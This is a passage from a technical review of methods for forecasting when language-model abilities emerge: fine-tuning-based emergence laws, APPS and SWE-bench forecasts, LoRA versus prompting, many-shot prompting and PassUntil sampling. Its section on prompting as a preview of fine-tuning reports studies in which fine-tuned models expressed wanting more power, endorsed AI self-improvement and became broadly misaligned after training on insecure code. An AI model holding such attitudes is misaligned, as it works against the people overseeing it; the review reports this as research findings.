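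The reported errors may also be somewhat optimistic because Snell and colleagues judged the law's formula and the choice of *D*₀ by how well they forecast these same four tasks, with the larger models' scores available throughout. In a blind test, they would fix both choices before applying them to new tasks.

### Choosing between training corpora

The application to data quality comes closest to a fresh test. A developer choosing between two corpora would like to know which one leads to a more capable model without training a large model on each. Snell and colleagues fitted a separate law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each OpenLLaMA version on MMLU, using loss on C4 as the common scale.

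The law predicted thresholds of 2.254 nats for the first version and 2.311 for the second, against observed points of 2.226 and 2.318. Both errors were small and the order was right, but the predicted gap between the versions was only about 60% of the observed gap. Each sampled interval contained its observed point, and the two intervals narrowly avoided overlapping. The first version used the same task and models as the main test, where the interval had missed the observed point, so changing the measure of loss was enough to bring the observed point inside the interval.

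One correct ordering is weak evidence, since a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. The second version also emerged first on CommonsenseQA, but Snell and colleagues report no forecast for that comparison.

It is also unclear what an earlier threshold shows about a corpus. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 pretrained models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about seven points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same compute. The difference vanished when every model was fine-tuned on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. It also vanished when the multiple-choice format was dropped and models were scored on the probability they assigned to the text of each answer. The paper concluded that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions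 and did not necessarily know more. A model could therefore reach the MMLU threshold earlier because its corpus contains more exam-like text, which may not help with anything else.

### Replication and criticism

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the held-out test on these benchmarks. The SWE-bench study applied the law to a new task instead.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found independent evidence for the shift that the law depends on. They fine-tuned the older models in their collection and tracked the MMLU threshold. The threshold was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP before fine-tuning, 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 examples, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000 and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, a 23-fold reduction in all. Results on GSM8K were similar. The models came from many families and the training questions came from other benchmarks, so the shift isn't limited to OpenLLaMA or to training on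 MMLU's own questions. But the researchers didn't try to infer the prompted threshold from the fine-tuned ones, which a forecast requires.

Little criticism has been published. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that the method reaches only about four times ahead and leaves open whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability or speeds up its arrival, both of which Snell and colleagues had acknowledged. The survey also describes a more difficult case, in which Elhady and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on Basque text, once with Basque alone and once with a fifth of the text in English. Both versions reached almost the same loss on held-out Basque, but the version with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. An emergence law based on that loss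 would give both versions the same forecast. Because the versions were trained on different mixtures, though, the case mostly confirms that a law fitted to one mixture shouldn't be applied to another.

### The missing false-alarm rate

All four tasks were known to emerge, so the study couldn't measure the method's false-positive rate, or how often it gives a warning for tasks that don't emerge.

This gap is more serious because the form of the law doesn't allow a forecast that an ability will never emerge. As long as fine-tuning lifts some checkpoints above guessing, the fit will return a value for the point of emergence. A forecaster can't safely treat an implausibly low predicted loss as a sign that the ability won't emerge. The CommonsenseQA forecast with one checkpoint withheld probably gave such a value, even though that ability was close to emerging.

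The method might forecast some abilities too early. Suppose a researcher asks models to identify words whose third letter is a vowel, without stating the rule. Several hundred examples could teach a weak model to classify new words correctly. Stronger checkpoints might need fewer examples, producing the orderly shift the law requires. But five examples in a prompt fit many other rules, so larger models might still be guessing well past the forecast threshold.

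A proper test would begin with a list of tasks on which small checkpoints score at chance, chosen without looking at any larger model's scores and including some like the invented word class. For each task, the researchers would record whether fine-tuning works and the threshold the law predicts, and they would issue a warning if that threshold lies within, say, four times the compute of the strongest checkpoint. They would prompt the larger models in the same family only after that, then count the false alarms and missed abilities. The list would have to be long because even if the method raised no false alarms on ten tasks that fail to emerge, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 such tasks.

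Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran a small, similar test with a different warning sign. The ability was induction, which means predicting that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier. The warning sign was an attention component that attends to the previous token and usually forms before induction does. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that could learn induction and 15 models that could not, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the 30 models, the component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training run. Howe then froze the forecasting rule and applied it to 20 new runs in two new settings. Induction appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of them, and the rule raised no false alarms on six further models that couldn't learn it.

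Howe next built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The same rule raised ten false alarms on ten models that could not learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required the first behavioural signs of copying, raised none. The earlier, easier negative cases had made the original rule look much less prone to false alarms than it was. Fine-tuning may also give false alarms, because a model can succeed after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to what it will learn from further pretraining.

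Howe argues that earlier work, including the emergence law, never properly scored its forecasts. This gives too little credit to Snell and colleagues, who attached numbers and intervals to their forecasts for held-out models, but Howe is right that the earlier work lacks negative cases. Howe's own evidence is limited to one ability in very small models and comes from a single-author preprint whose advance predictions are logged only in the author's own code repository.

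Extending the approach to large models would be expensive, because a developer usually trains only one model of each kind and has no matching version that lacks the ability. Small models may provide such comparisons more cheaply, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that whether a model acquires an ability depends heavily on its random starting weights.

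## Forecasts for programming tasks

Snell and colleagues could check the emergence law on the four language benchmarks against larger models that already had the abilities. They then used LLaMA 2 to forecast when a model that nobody had built would start solving hard programming problems. A 2025 workshop paper later fitted the law to models learning to repair real software. Nearly all the evidence on programming comes from fitting curves to known scores, which is much easier than forecasting the score of an untested model.

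### APPS and LLaMA 2

Each APPS task is a written problem that calls for a complete program. Snell and colleagues put two solved problems in the prompt. In one, the program must find a meeting point for robots, some of which can't move in certain directions. With these examples and one attempt per problem, the LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems (2 in 5,000), and the 70-billion model solved 0.16% (8 in 5,000).

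The models could program a little, since they did much better on two easier tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Snell and colleagues therefore expected that a larger model trained on the same data would eventually start solving APPS problems, even though Meta had reportedly not optimised that data for code. They counted all three models as pre-emergence. Eight correct programs in 5,000 is better than guessing, because random text almost never forms a working program, but a forecaster couldn't tell from the three scores whether the ability was about to appear.

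The researchers fine-tuned each model on the full training set and on two random draws of each of nine smaller sizes, down to 1/256 of the problems, for 57 runs in total. They kept every supplied solution to each problem they drew. Fine-tuning again moved the point of emergence toward weaker models, so the shift also occurs on a much harder task and in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

That result describes models the researchers already had. To make the forecast, they extrapolated the fitted law down to two examples, the number in the prompt, which put the point of emergence at a loss of 1.361 nats. The 70-billion-parameter model's loss was 1.5 nats, so it would have to fall by about 0.14 nats to reach that point (Snell and colleagues round this to 0.15).

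Locating a corner requires three or more models. When Snell and colleagues refitted the law on the language benchmarks using only three late checkpoints, 8 of 12 forecasts were within 0.1 nats, and the other four were off by 0.16 to 1.66 nats. The LLaMA 2 models are at least well spread out, with 0.25 nats between the weakest and the strongest.

### From loss to model size

To turn this loss into a model size, Snell and colleagues used a formula for how LLaMA 2's loss falls as the number of parameters grows:

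loss = *a* / *N*^*b* + *c*

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. The constant *c* is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on the same text. Scaling formulas normally have a separate term for the amount of text, but that amount is the same for every LLaMA 2 model, so *c* can include that term. The researchers fitted the curve to the losses of the three models they had fine-tuned and a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta did not release.

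Refitting the formula to the same four losses gives *a* ≈ 1.60, *b* ≈ 0.088 and *c* ≈ 0.40. These values give the size at which the loss reaches 1.361. Subtracting 0.40 from 1.361 leaves 0.961. Dividing 1.60 by 0.961 gives about 1.66, and raising that to the power 1/0.088 gives about 325 billion parameters, as Snell and colleagues report. The same steps convert their two 90% intervals to model sizes. Training compute is proportional to size when the amount of text is fixed, so the last column also gives the compute relative to the 70-billion-parameter model.

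| Forecast | Loss (nats) | Parameters | Relative to the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, early end | 1.393 | 225 billion | 3.2 times |
| Posterior sampling, early end | 1.386 | 244 billion | 3.5 times |
| Best forecast | 1.361 | about 325 billion | 4.6 times |
| Posterior sampling, late end | 1.324 | 509 billion | 7.3 times |
| Bootstrap, late end | 1.285 | 830 billion | 11.9 times |

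The longest lead that passed a test was 4.3 times, on MMLU, and even the best forecast reaches slightly further ahead than that. Converting loss to model size also magnifies errors, because loss falls slowly as size grows. With an error of 0.1 nats, the tolerance on the language benchmarks, the true threshold could be anywhere from roughly 110 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

The published ranges leave out the uncertainty in the curve. The four losses are rough readings, in multiples of 0.025 nats, and are too few and too imprecise to determine which curve is right. If *c* is set to 1.0 and the other constants are refitted, the curve still passes within 0.005 nats of every point, but the forecast rises from 325 to about 465 billion parameters.

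### Why no released model tests the forecast

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the APPS forecast. Meta later released a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, a size inside the forecast range, but trained it on a different and much larger body of text.

Because of that difference, the 405-billion-parameter model can't test the forecast for LLaMA 2. Training on more text lowers the loss at any given size, so the conversion from loss to parameters no longer holds. The loss threshold doesn't carry over to a different corpus either. Even if the larger model solves many APPS problems, the forecast could still be too early or too late.

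A direct test would need a model of several hundred billion parameters trained on LLaMA 2's two trillion tokens. Only Meta could run this test, because the corpus is proprietary, and Meta has little reason to spend that much on an outdated training method. A more practical option is for researchers to repeat the experiment in a model family whose larger members can already solve APPS problems, and hide those models' scores until they have recorded their forecast.

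### Fine-tuned models on SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task is a reported fault in a real software project, and a model succeeds if the project's tests pass after the model changes the code. The model usually works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. A program called a harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports experiments on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. The researchers varied the amount of training data and fitted an emergence law to the scores, with an R² of 0.95 for LLaMA and 0.99 for Qwen.

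R² is the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The typical errors were 2.22 for LLaMA and 1.02 for Qwen, presumably in percentage points. Together with the R² values, these errors imply that the scores in each fit had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Many smooth rising curves will achieve a high R² on scores that vary this much and rise with the number of examples. The emergence law is also flexible because it has five adjustable constants. A high R² on the fitted points shows that the law can describe those scores, but it doesn't show that the law can predict scores left out of the fit.

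The abstract names no larger model whose score the researchers held back, and it says only that tracking small models "may allow" predictions about larger ones. If each fit used a single pretrained model, as the abstract suggests, all its points share one pretraining loss, *L*, and the fit cannot determine how far the prompted threshold is from the model. Above the floor, the law predicts a score of *A* times the distance between *E*(*D*) and *L*. Doubling *A* and halving all those distances leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the same data fit a prompted threshold either 0.1 or 0.2 nats beyond the model. For a model like the 70-billion LLaMA 2, reaching those thresholds would take about three and ten times the compute, respectively. Determining which is right requires scores from models with different pretraining losses.

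Qwen3-32B would have been an obvious model to hold out. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that it scored 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, apparently without fine-tuning for the task. A forecaster could have used the 14-billion-parameter model to predict that score. Both models would need to use the same harness, since agents' scores depend on it.

The 5% starting score is also a problem, because a model that repairs one fault in 20 has already passed the point of emergence. A random edit to a large project will almost never repair a fault, so guessing would score close to zero. Some of the model's successes might come from trivial faults, but the researchers would have to measure the score that such faults alone produce before calling the model pre-emergence. If 5% reflects real ability, they could already have extrapolated from prompted scores in the ordinary way,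 and the study did not test the method where it is most needed.

The source of the training examples also matters, but the abstract doesn't identify it. Developers often train software agents on recorded solutions by stronger models. This can teach a weaker model methods it would not have found by itself, so the result is less clear evidence of what more pretraining would bring. SWE-bench Verified has also become much less useful as a benchmark for new forecasts. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) describes recent models as saturating it, and OpenAI's auditors found flawed tests in more than half of the 138 difficult problems they examined.

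### Tasks that combine several skills

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills, as an agent does. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on many tasks at once with limited data often failed to improve a model's general abilities. The APPS forecast was better than that warning might suggest, but solving an APPS problem only requires writing a single program, without searching files or reacting to results.

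Fine-tuning can raise SWE-bench scores, but it is harder to tell which skill improved. In the results that *SWE-TRACE* compiles, Qwen3-32B goes from 23.2% to 52.6% in the same harness after another group fine-tuned it. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that models with no post-training score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, even with many attempts, because they can't reliably write the commands that the harness accepts. Fine-tuning could teach a model to write those commands without making it any better at finding and fixing bugs.

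The emergence law, which has only one corner, can also give a wrong forecast for a combined task. Suppose that a repair requires both reasoning about code and using the harness, and that a model succeeds only once its loss is low enough for both. Suppose also that reasoning requires a loss of 2.0 nats however many examples the model trains on, while harness use requires 2.2 nats after 10,000 examples, 2.0 after 500 and 1.69 after five. With training sets of 500 to 10,000 examples, reasoning sets the limit and the measured corner stays at 2.0. A forecaster who extended that flat line would predict 2.0 nats for a prompt with five examples. The true threshold would be 1.69, so the forecast would place emergence 0.31 nats too early despite a perfect fit to the measured points.

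One way to reduce this problem is to test the skills separately. Yu and colleagues take a stronger agent's successful repair and rerun the tests after each code change to find the first change that makes them pass. They then give a weaker model the whole record up to that change, so it doesn't have to operate the harness from the beginning. They measure the probability the model assigns to the successful change, whether it can pick that change out from failed alternatives, and whether any of several attempts of its own passes the tests.

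Yu and colleagues compared these three measures with the scores that ten models reached on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations were 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988 (the last with 16 attempts). Existing programming tests that don't involve an agent predicted the scores less well. Their correlations ranged from 0.830 for one version of RepoBench, which tests code completion within whole projects, to −0.394 for HumanEval, which tests writing short functions.

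These correlations don't confirm the emergence law, because Yu and colleagues ranked models by their results after post-training and did not forecast the loss at which an ability would appear with more pretraining. They also had the final scores of all ten models when they compared measures. For example, restricting the probability measure to the decisive step raised its correlation from 0.915 to 0.964 on those ten models. Ranking models released later would be a stronger test.

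Pretraining data may matter as much as size for agent skills. *APTBench* (2025), a set of tests for models before post-training, found a clear gap between the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its larger siblings, and interprets this as evidence of a minimum size for agent abilities. But Qwen3-4B also beat SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size and design, by 59.2% on the software tasks, and the paper attributes most such gaps to training data. Yu and colleagues later found APTBench questions whose marked answer was wrong or not the only correct one, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, such a large gap between similar models suggests that agent forecasts, too, are limited to models trained on a single corpus.

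## Prompts, prefix tuning and weight updates compared

Fitting the emergence law takes a lot of compute. For MMLU alone, Snell and colleagues needed 78 fine-tuning runs, each of which could change every weight in a 3-billion-parameter model. An adaptation method that uses less compute could replace full fine-tuning only if it also raised some pre-emergence models above chance. If the method doesn't shift the point of emergence, those models still score at chance after adaptation, and a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from.

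Snell and colleagues tried three alternatives: putting examples in the prompt, prefix tuning and LoRA. They tested only on MMLU, but ran each method on the same OpenLLaMA checkpoints in all three sizes, so the results are directly comparable.

### Three alternatives on the same checkpoints

In few-shot prompting, the solved examples enter the model as ordinary text. The model turns each token into a vector, and its attention layers use the examples' vectors when processing the new question. Snell and colleagues compared prompts containing five solved questions with prompts containing none, and found that accuracy began to rise at about the same loss with both.

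This is a weak test of what prompting can do, because the emergence law implies only a small shift over such a range. In the invented worked example, going from one fine-tuning example to five moves the threshold by 0.04 nats. Even if an example in a prompt had as much effect as one in a training set, five of them might not have moved the threshold noticeably.

Prefix tuning is a better test because it learns from a training set, as fine-tuning does. It places a few vectors before the question, where few-shot prompting would put worked examples. These vectors don't have to match real words. Training adjusts them to make the correct answers to the training questions more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. Snell and colleagues used eight vectors, generated by a small two-layer network. The point of emergence didn't move, but models already past it scored higher with the prefix than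 without. The prefix must therefore have learned something useful, so a complete failure of training can't explain why the point of emergence stayed where it was.

LoRA does change the weights, but only in a restricted way. Consider a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning can adjust each of its 16,777,216 numbers separately. LoRA at rank 1 freezes the matrix *W* and trains a column *b* and a row *a* of 4,096 numbers each:

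new matrix = *W* + *s* · *b* · *a*

The scale *s* is fixed in advance. The weight in row *i* and column *j* changes by *s* times the *i*-th number in *b* times the *j*-th number in *a*. Every weight can change, but 8,192 trained numbers determine all the changes, one for every 2,048 weights in the matrix. The update adds one fixed vector to the matrix's output, in proportion to how strongly the input matches one pattern. A rank of 64 allows 64 such pairs of pattern and vector and trains 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as the matrix has weights.

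Snell and colleagues tried LoRA at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 64, and every rank moved the point of emergence about as far as full fine-tuning did. It is easier to explain how such a simple change could do this if the weaker models already had most of what MMLU requires, though the result doesn't prove that they did. The changes to the weights weren't small, because the researchers set LoRA's scale to make them similar in magnitude to those of full fine-tuning.

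Of the three alternatives, only LoRA is a plausible substitute in a forecast. We don't yet know whether it would forecast equally well, because the comparison varied LoRA's rank but not the number of training examples. Testing this would require repeating the subset runs with LoRA and checking whether the fitted law gives the same answer.

### Whether the weights have to change

Snell and colleagues conclude that updating the model's parameters "may be necessary" to shift the point of emergence. They are right to be cautious. They tested only one task, MMLU, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the difference between models on it comes from practice with multiple-choice questions. A method that fails to teach weak models the multiple-choice format might still help them with GSM8K, where they write out their reasoning.

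Prefix tuning may have failed to produce a shift because the prefix was poorly trained. When the researchers tried a longer prefix, or trained the vectors directly without the small network, training became less stable and the scores were generally worse. The number of trained values doesn't obviously explain why LoRA succeeded, because prefix tuning and rank-1 LoRA both train a tiny fraction of the values that full fine-tuning does. However, a prefix can only add to the information the model processes, while LoRA changes how the model processes it. The results are consistent with either this difference or poor prefix training being the cause.

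The other gap is that no prompt in the comparison held more than five examples. Snell and colleagues say that hundreds or thousands of examples might produce a larger shift, but they could hardly have tested this on OpenLLaMA. Its context length is 2,048 tokens, which would fit only about 20 questions at 100 tokens each.

### Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples

Newer models accept much longer inputs, which makes it possible to put hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, a method called many-shot prompting. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues as showing that accuracy often improves with more examples, particularly on structured tasks.

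Their own experiments include what looks like a pre-emergence model that a long prompt lifted above chance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, before any post-training and without changing its weights, on Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Random guessing would get about 1.3% right. The model performed near chance with 77 to 385 examples in the prompt. It reached 33.9% with 3,850 examples and 35.9% with 5,390, which filled its 128,000-token window.

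Llama-3.1-8B probably already had the ability, so this result may not contradict the idea that weights have to change. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older Llama-2-7B, whose 4,000-token window holds roughly 150 of these examples, got 56% right on the same task. However, Bertsch and colleagues allowed the model to output only valid category names, and they note that models may otherwise produce invalid ones when the prompt contains few examples. A model that understands the messages but answers in the wrong words scores close to zero, so much of Llama-3.1-8B's later improvement may have come from learning the list of categories. The version of Llama-3.1-8B with post-training scored 80.8% with 3,850 examples, which also suggests that the low scores were due more to trouble following the task's format than to trouble understanding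 banking messages.

Bertsch and colleagues found that going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets. But they left out tasks on which longer prompts don't help. One of these, Discovery, is closer to the pre-emergence case than any dataset they kept. It asks for the word or phrase that links two sentences, and accuracy was near zero at every prompt length. This is only one task, and a near-zero score could again have several causes, but it shows that more examples don't always help a failing model.

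Bertsch and colleagues' explanation for the gains also gives a reason to doubt that they would carry over to MMLU. They suggest that the model uses attention to pick out the examples most like the new question, rather than working out a general rule from all of them. To test this, they stopped the examples from attending to distant examples in the prompt, but still let the new question attend to all of them. Accuracy was nearly as high as before. This kind of retrieval suits Banking77, where a message about a lost card probably resembles several of the examples, but a solved anatomy question in MMLU rarely contains the answer to another.

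Results on harder tasks fit this account. Upasani and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. It scored 48.0% with no examples, 51.9% with four and 48.8% with 32. On GSM8K, four examples raised its score from 87.6% to 94.7%, and 28 more added only 0.1 points. A capable model seems to need only a few examples to recognize the task, and further ones add little.

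Adding examples affects prompting and weight updates differently. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compared the two on short tasks such as giving antonyms and translating words from English to French. Prompted accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example to 89.3% with 16, but only to 89.6% with 32, while ordinary training and LoRA were still improving at 32. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in a prompt could match fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data, but prompted accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples. On nearly all their datasets, Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop in prompted accuracy as they added examples. They agree that prompting makes better use of a small set of examples, and on most of their datasets full fine-tuning did best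 when it had far more examples than fit in a prompt.

Long prompts resemble the shift behind the emergence law in one respect, because more examples can partly make up for a weaker model, as they do in fine-tuning. Upasani and colleagues compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models on Banking77 and found that the larger one did better with small and moderate numbers of examples, but the smaller one caught up as the prompt grew. Both models had been through post-training and were already far above chance, though, so the result is little help in locating a threshold.

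Settling the matter would take a series of checkpoints from before and after a known point of emergence, all able to read very long prompts. Researchers would increase the number of examples from five to several thousand and see whether accuracy begins to rise at a higher loss. Such a series is hard to find because developers often extend a model's context window only near the end of pretraining. Extending it in the earlier checkpoints afterwards would require more training, which would change the weights the experiment is supposed to hold fixed.

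### Prompting as a predictor of fine-tuning

Developers can also use prompting to forecast how fine-tuning will change the same model. They put a few examples from a planned training set in the prompt, ask about other subjects and look for unwanted changes in the answers. If this worked reliably, they could find out that a training set would give the model strange views before paying to train on it.

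In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about subjects such as economics and music. For comparison, they gave the original model five examples from the same set and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. Another model rated the political lean of the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how much each method changed the original model's rating on new questions about the trained topic and on questions about the environment.

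| Training answers | Trained topic, fine-tuned | Trained topic, prompted | Environment, fine-tuned | Environment, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Preference for classical music | −0.18 | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Openness to all music | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.17 |

On economics, the trained topic, prompting reproduced most of the change from fine-tuning. On the environment, it captured most of the leftward shift but only a quarter of the rightward one. On criminal justice, the prompt with right-leaning economics moved the answers slightly left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.28 to the right. For right-leaning economics, then, prompting sometimes got even the direction of the change wrong, although Graham and colleagues describe it as an easy way to preview that direction.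 Prompting also didn't always come close to fine-tuning on the trained topic, as the classical-music row shows.

Graham and colleagues also applied the method to data from two earlier studies. In the first, Chua and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,200 examples, half of which had the model claim to be conscious. They then measured how often it expressed each of 20 attitudes, such as wanting more power, and found an average rate of 31.5%. Graham and colleagues put 10 of the consciousness examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, and got an average of 27.4%.

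The averages are close because large differences on individual attitudes partly cancel. The fine-tuned model called AI self-improvement a good thing 94% of the time, and the prompted model did so 50% of the time. For wanting more power, the rates were 51% and 87%. The typical gap per attitude, calculated from the published rates, is about 14 percentage points. The two sets of rates still have a correlation of about 0.78, so the prompt gave a fair idea of which attitudes would be common in the fine-tuned model, but a poor estimate of how common each would be.

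The second dataset came from Betley and colleagues, who had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Prompting with examples of insecure code didn't reproduce this. On eight test questions, where a higher score means better-behaved answers, the prompted model averaged 94.2 and the fine-tuned one 87.8. More than half of that gap comes from one question, about what the model would wish for, on which the prompted model scored 98 and the fine-tuned one 66. Graham and colleagues suggest that a prompt can't override a model's safety training and that this kind of generalisation is harder to anticipate. However, Afonin and colleagues claim, in the title of a paper cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broadly misaligned models.

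A possible remedy is to train a model to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Given examples from one dataset and a question about another subject, it learns to produce the answer a model would give after fine-tuning on those examples. In early experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, this method beat ordinary prompting, but mostly on changes a person could also have guessed. It remains untested on surprising changes, where a forecast would be most valuable.

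### Why this is not a forecast of emergence

Even a perfect forecast of fine-tuning would not predict emergence, because it compares one model before and after fine-tuning, while emergence concerns a more capable model that no one has fine-tuned on the task. GPT-4.1 could also already discuss the environment and write about consciousness before fine-tuning changed which views it expressed, whereas a pre-emergence model can't yet do the task when prompted.

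The two results do not together show that prompting predicts emergence, even though one connects prompting to fine-tuning and the other connects fine-tuning to emergence. Prompting fails to predict the outcome of fine-tuning on exactly the tasks where a forecast is needed. OpenLLaMA checkpoints that scored the same on MMLU when prompted scored differently after fine-tuning, so the prompted scores could not have predicted the fine-tuned ones.

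Something other than the score on a single attempt might still carry a signal, such as the share of correct answers among many samples.

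## Repeated sampling as a sign of what further training will bring out

A language model can give different answers to the same problem when its tokens are sampled at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model that usually gets a problem wrong may therefore occasionally get it right. If these rare successes become steadily more common as models improve, their frequency could show how close a model is to gaining an ability, and a forecaster could measure it without training the model on any examples.

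The difficulty is the number of attempts it takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts will include at least one success only about 1% of the time. The chance rises to about 63% with 10,000 attempts and 95% with 30,000. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Even after 10,000 attempts with no success, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence).

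Researchers have to estimate the success rate separately for each problem, because very different models can have the same average over a test set. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts across 100 problems, and it gets 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem and never solves the others, it will still solve only one. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, it will solve about 63.

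Repeated sampling also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a four-option exam, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so a high pass@k on MMLU doesn't show that a model can answer the questions. Taking more samples to measure the success rate precisely would only recover the probability the model gives to the correct option, and Snell and colleagues found that this also stayed flat before the threshold.

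### How PassUntil measures tiny success rates

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PassUntil, a method for tasks where a sampled answer is almost never correct. A program samples answers to a problem one at a time, checks each one immediately and stops after *r* correct answers. If that took *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. Easy problems finish quickly, so most of the computation goes to hard ones. The researchers capped attempts at 10,000 per problem for code and 100,000 for other tasks.

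They usually set *r* to one or two to save time, which makes single estimates unreliable. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and *r* = 1, the estimates would average about nine times the true rate, because an early success produces a very large estimate.

The method needs a success rate above zero and an automatic check, such as tests that a program must pass. It also needs tasks that a model can't solve by accident. Hu and colleagues used a task called Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a string of emoji describes. Large and small models succeeded about equally often on films with titles like *It* and *Big*, because they sometimes produced those words by chance. The researchers removed nine such questions from a set of 50.

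### The forecast for a larger model

To extrapolate success rates, Hu and colleagues started from the observation that a model's loss falls predictably with size. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer shrinks toward zero as a power of *N*, the number of parameters in billions. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the losses add up, which gives

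success rate = exp(−*c* · *N*^(−*α*))

The constant *c* reflects how hard the task is for a one-billion-parameter model, and *α* reflects how quickly the success rate rises with model size. Plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* gives a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. The derivation makes two assumptions that are not strictly true: that one way of writing the answer dominates, and that all its tokens improve at the same speed.

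The researchers trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the curve to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the seventh. For the code models on HumanEval, the fit gave *c* = 3.54 and *α* = 0.29. With these values, the smallest model succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. The predicted success rate for the largest is exp(−3.54 × 2.45^(−0.29)), or about 6.5%. The actual rate was 5.99%.

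They then fitted a separate curve to each problem, because an average over the test set hides slow progress on hard problems once the easy ones are nearly solved. For problems with too few successes to fit, they extrapolated the model's loss on a reference solution and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship they had measured on easier problems.

| Task and model series | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
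|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known claim, a forecast that missed by only 0.05% of the actual rate, comes from the first row. This was the most accurate of four forecasts made with the same procedure. The others missed by about 2% on Date Understanding, 3% on the second HumanEval test and 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simpler fit did better.

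The largest model took about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, so the forecasts reached about as far ahead as those of the emergence law. But they didn't predict a jump from failure to success. The 1.5-billion-parameter code model already passed HumanEval on about 4% of attempts, by the fitted curve, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model still failed more than 99% of the time on Date Understanding and Emoji Movie. Hu and colleagues showed that tiny success rates grow in an orderly way over this range. Forecasting emergence requires such orderly growth, but they didn't test a forecast of emergence itself.

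### Accelerated emergence

The usual curve did not fit a group of eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after four examples. On five of the eight, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the curve, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes are uncertain.

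Hu and colleagues proved that, under their formula, progress slows relative to the usual curve when a model has to get several steps right to complete a task. If each step follows that curve, the easy steps improve first and the slowest one eventually limits performance on the whole task. This is the opposite of the sudden gains that are commonly explained by the need to get every step right.

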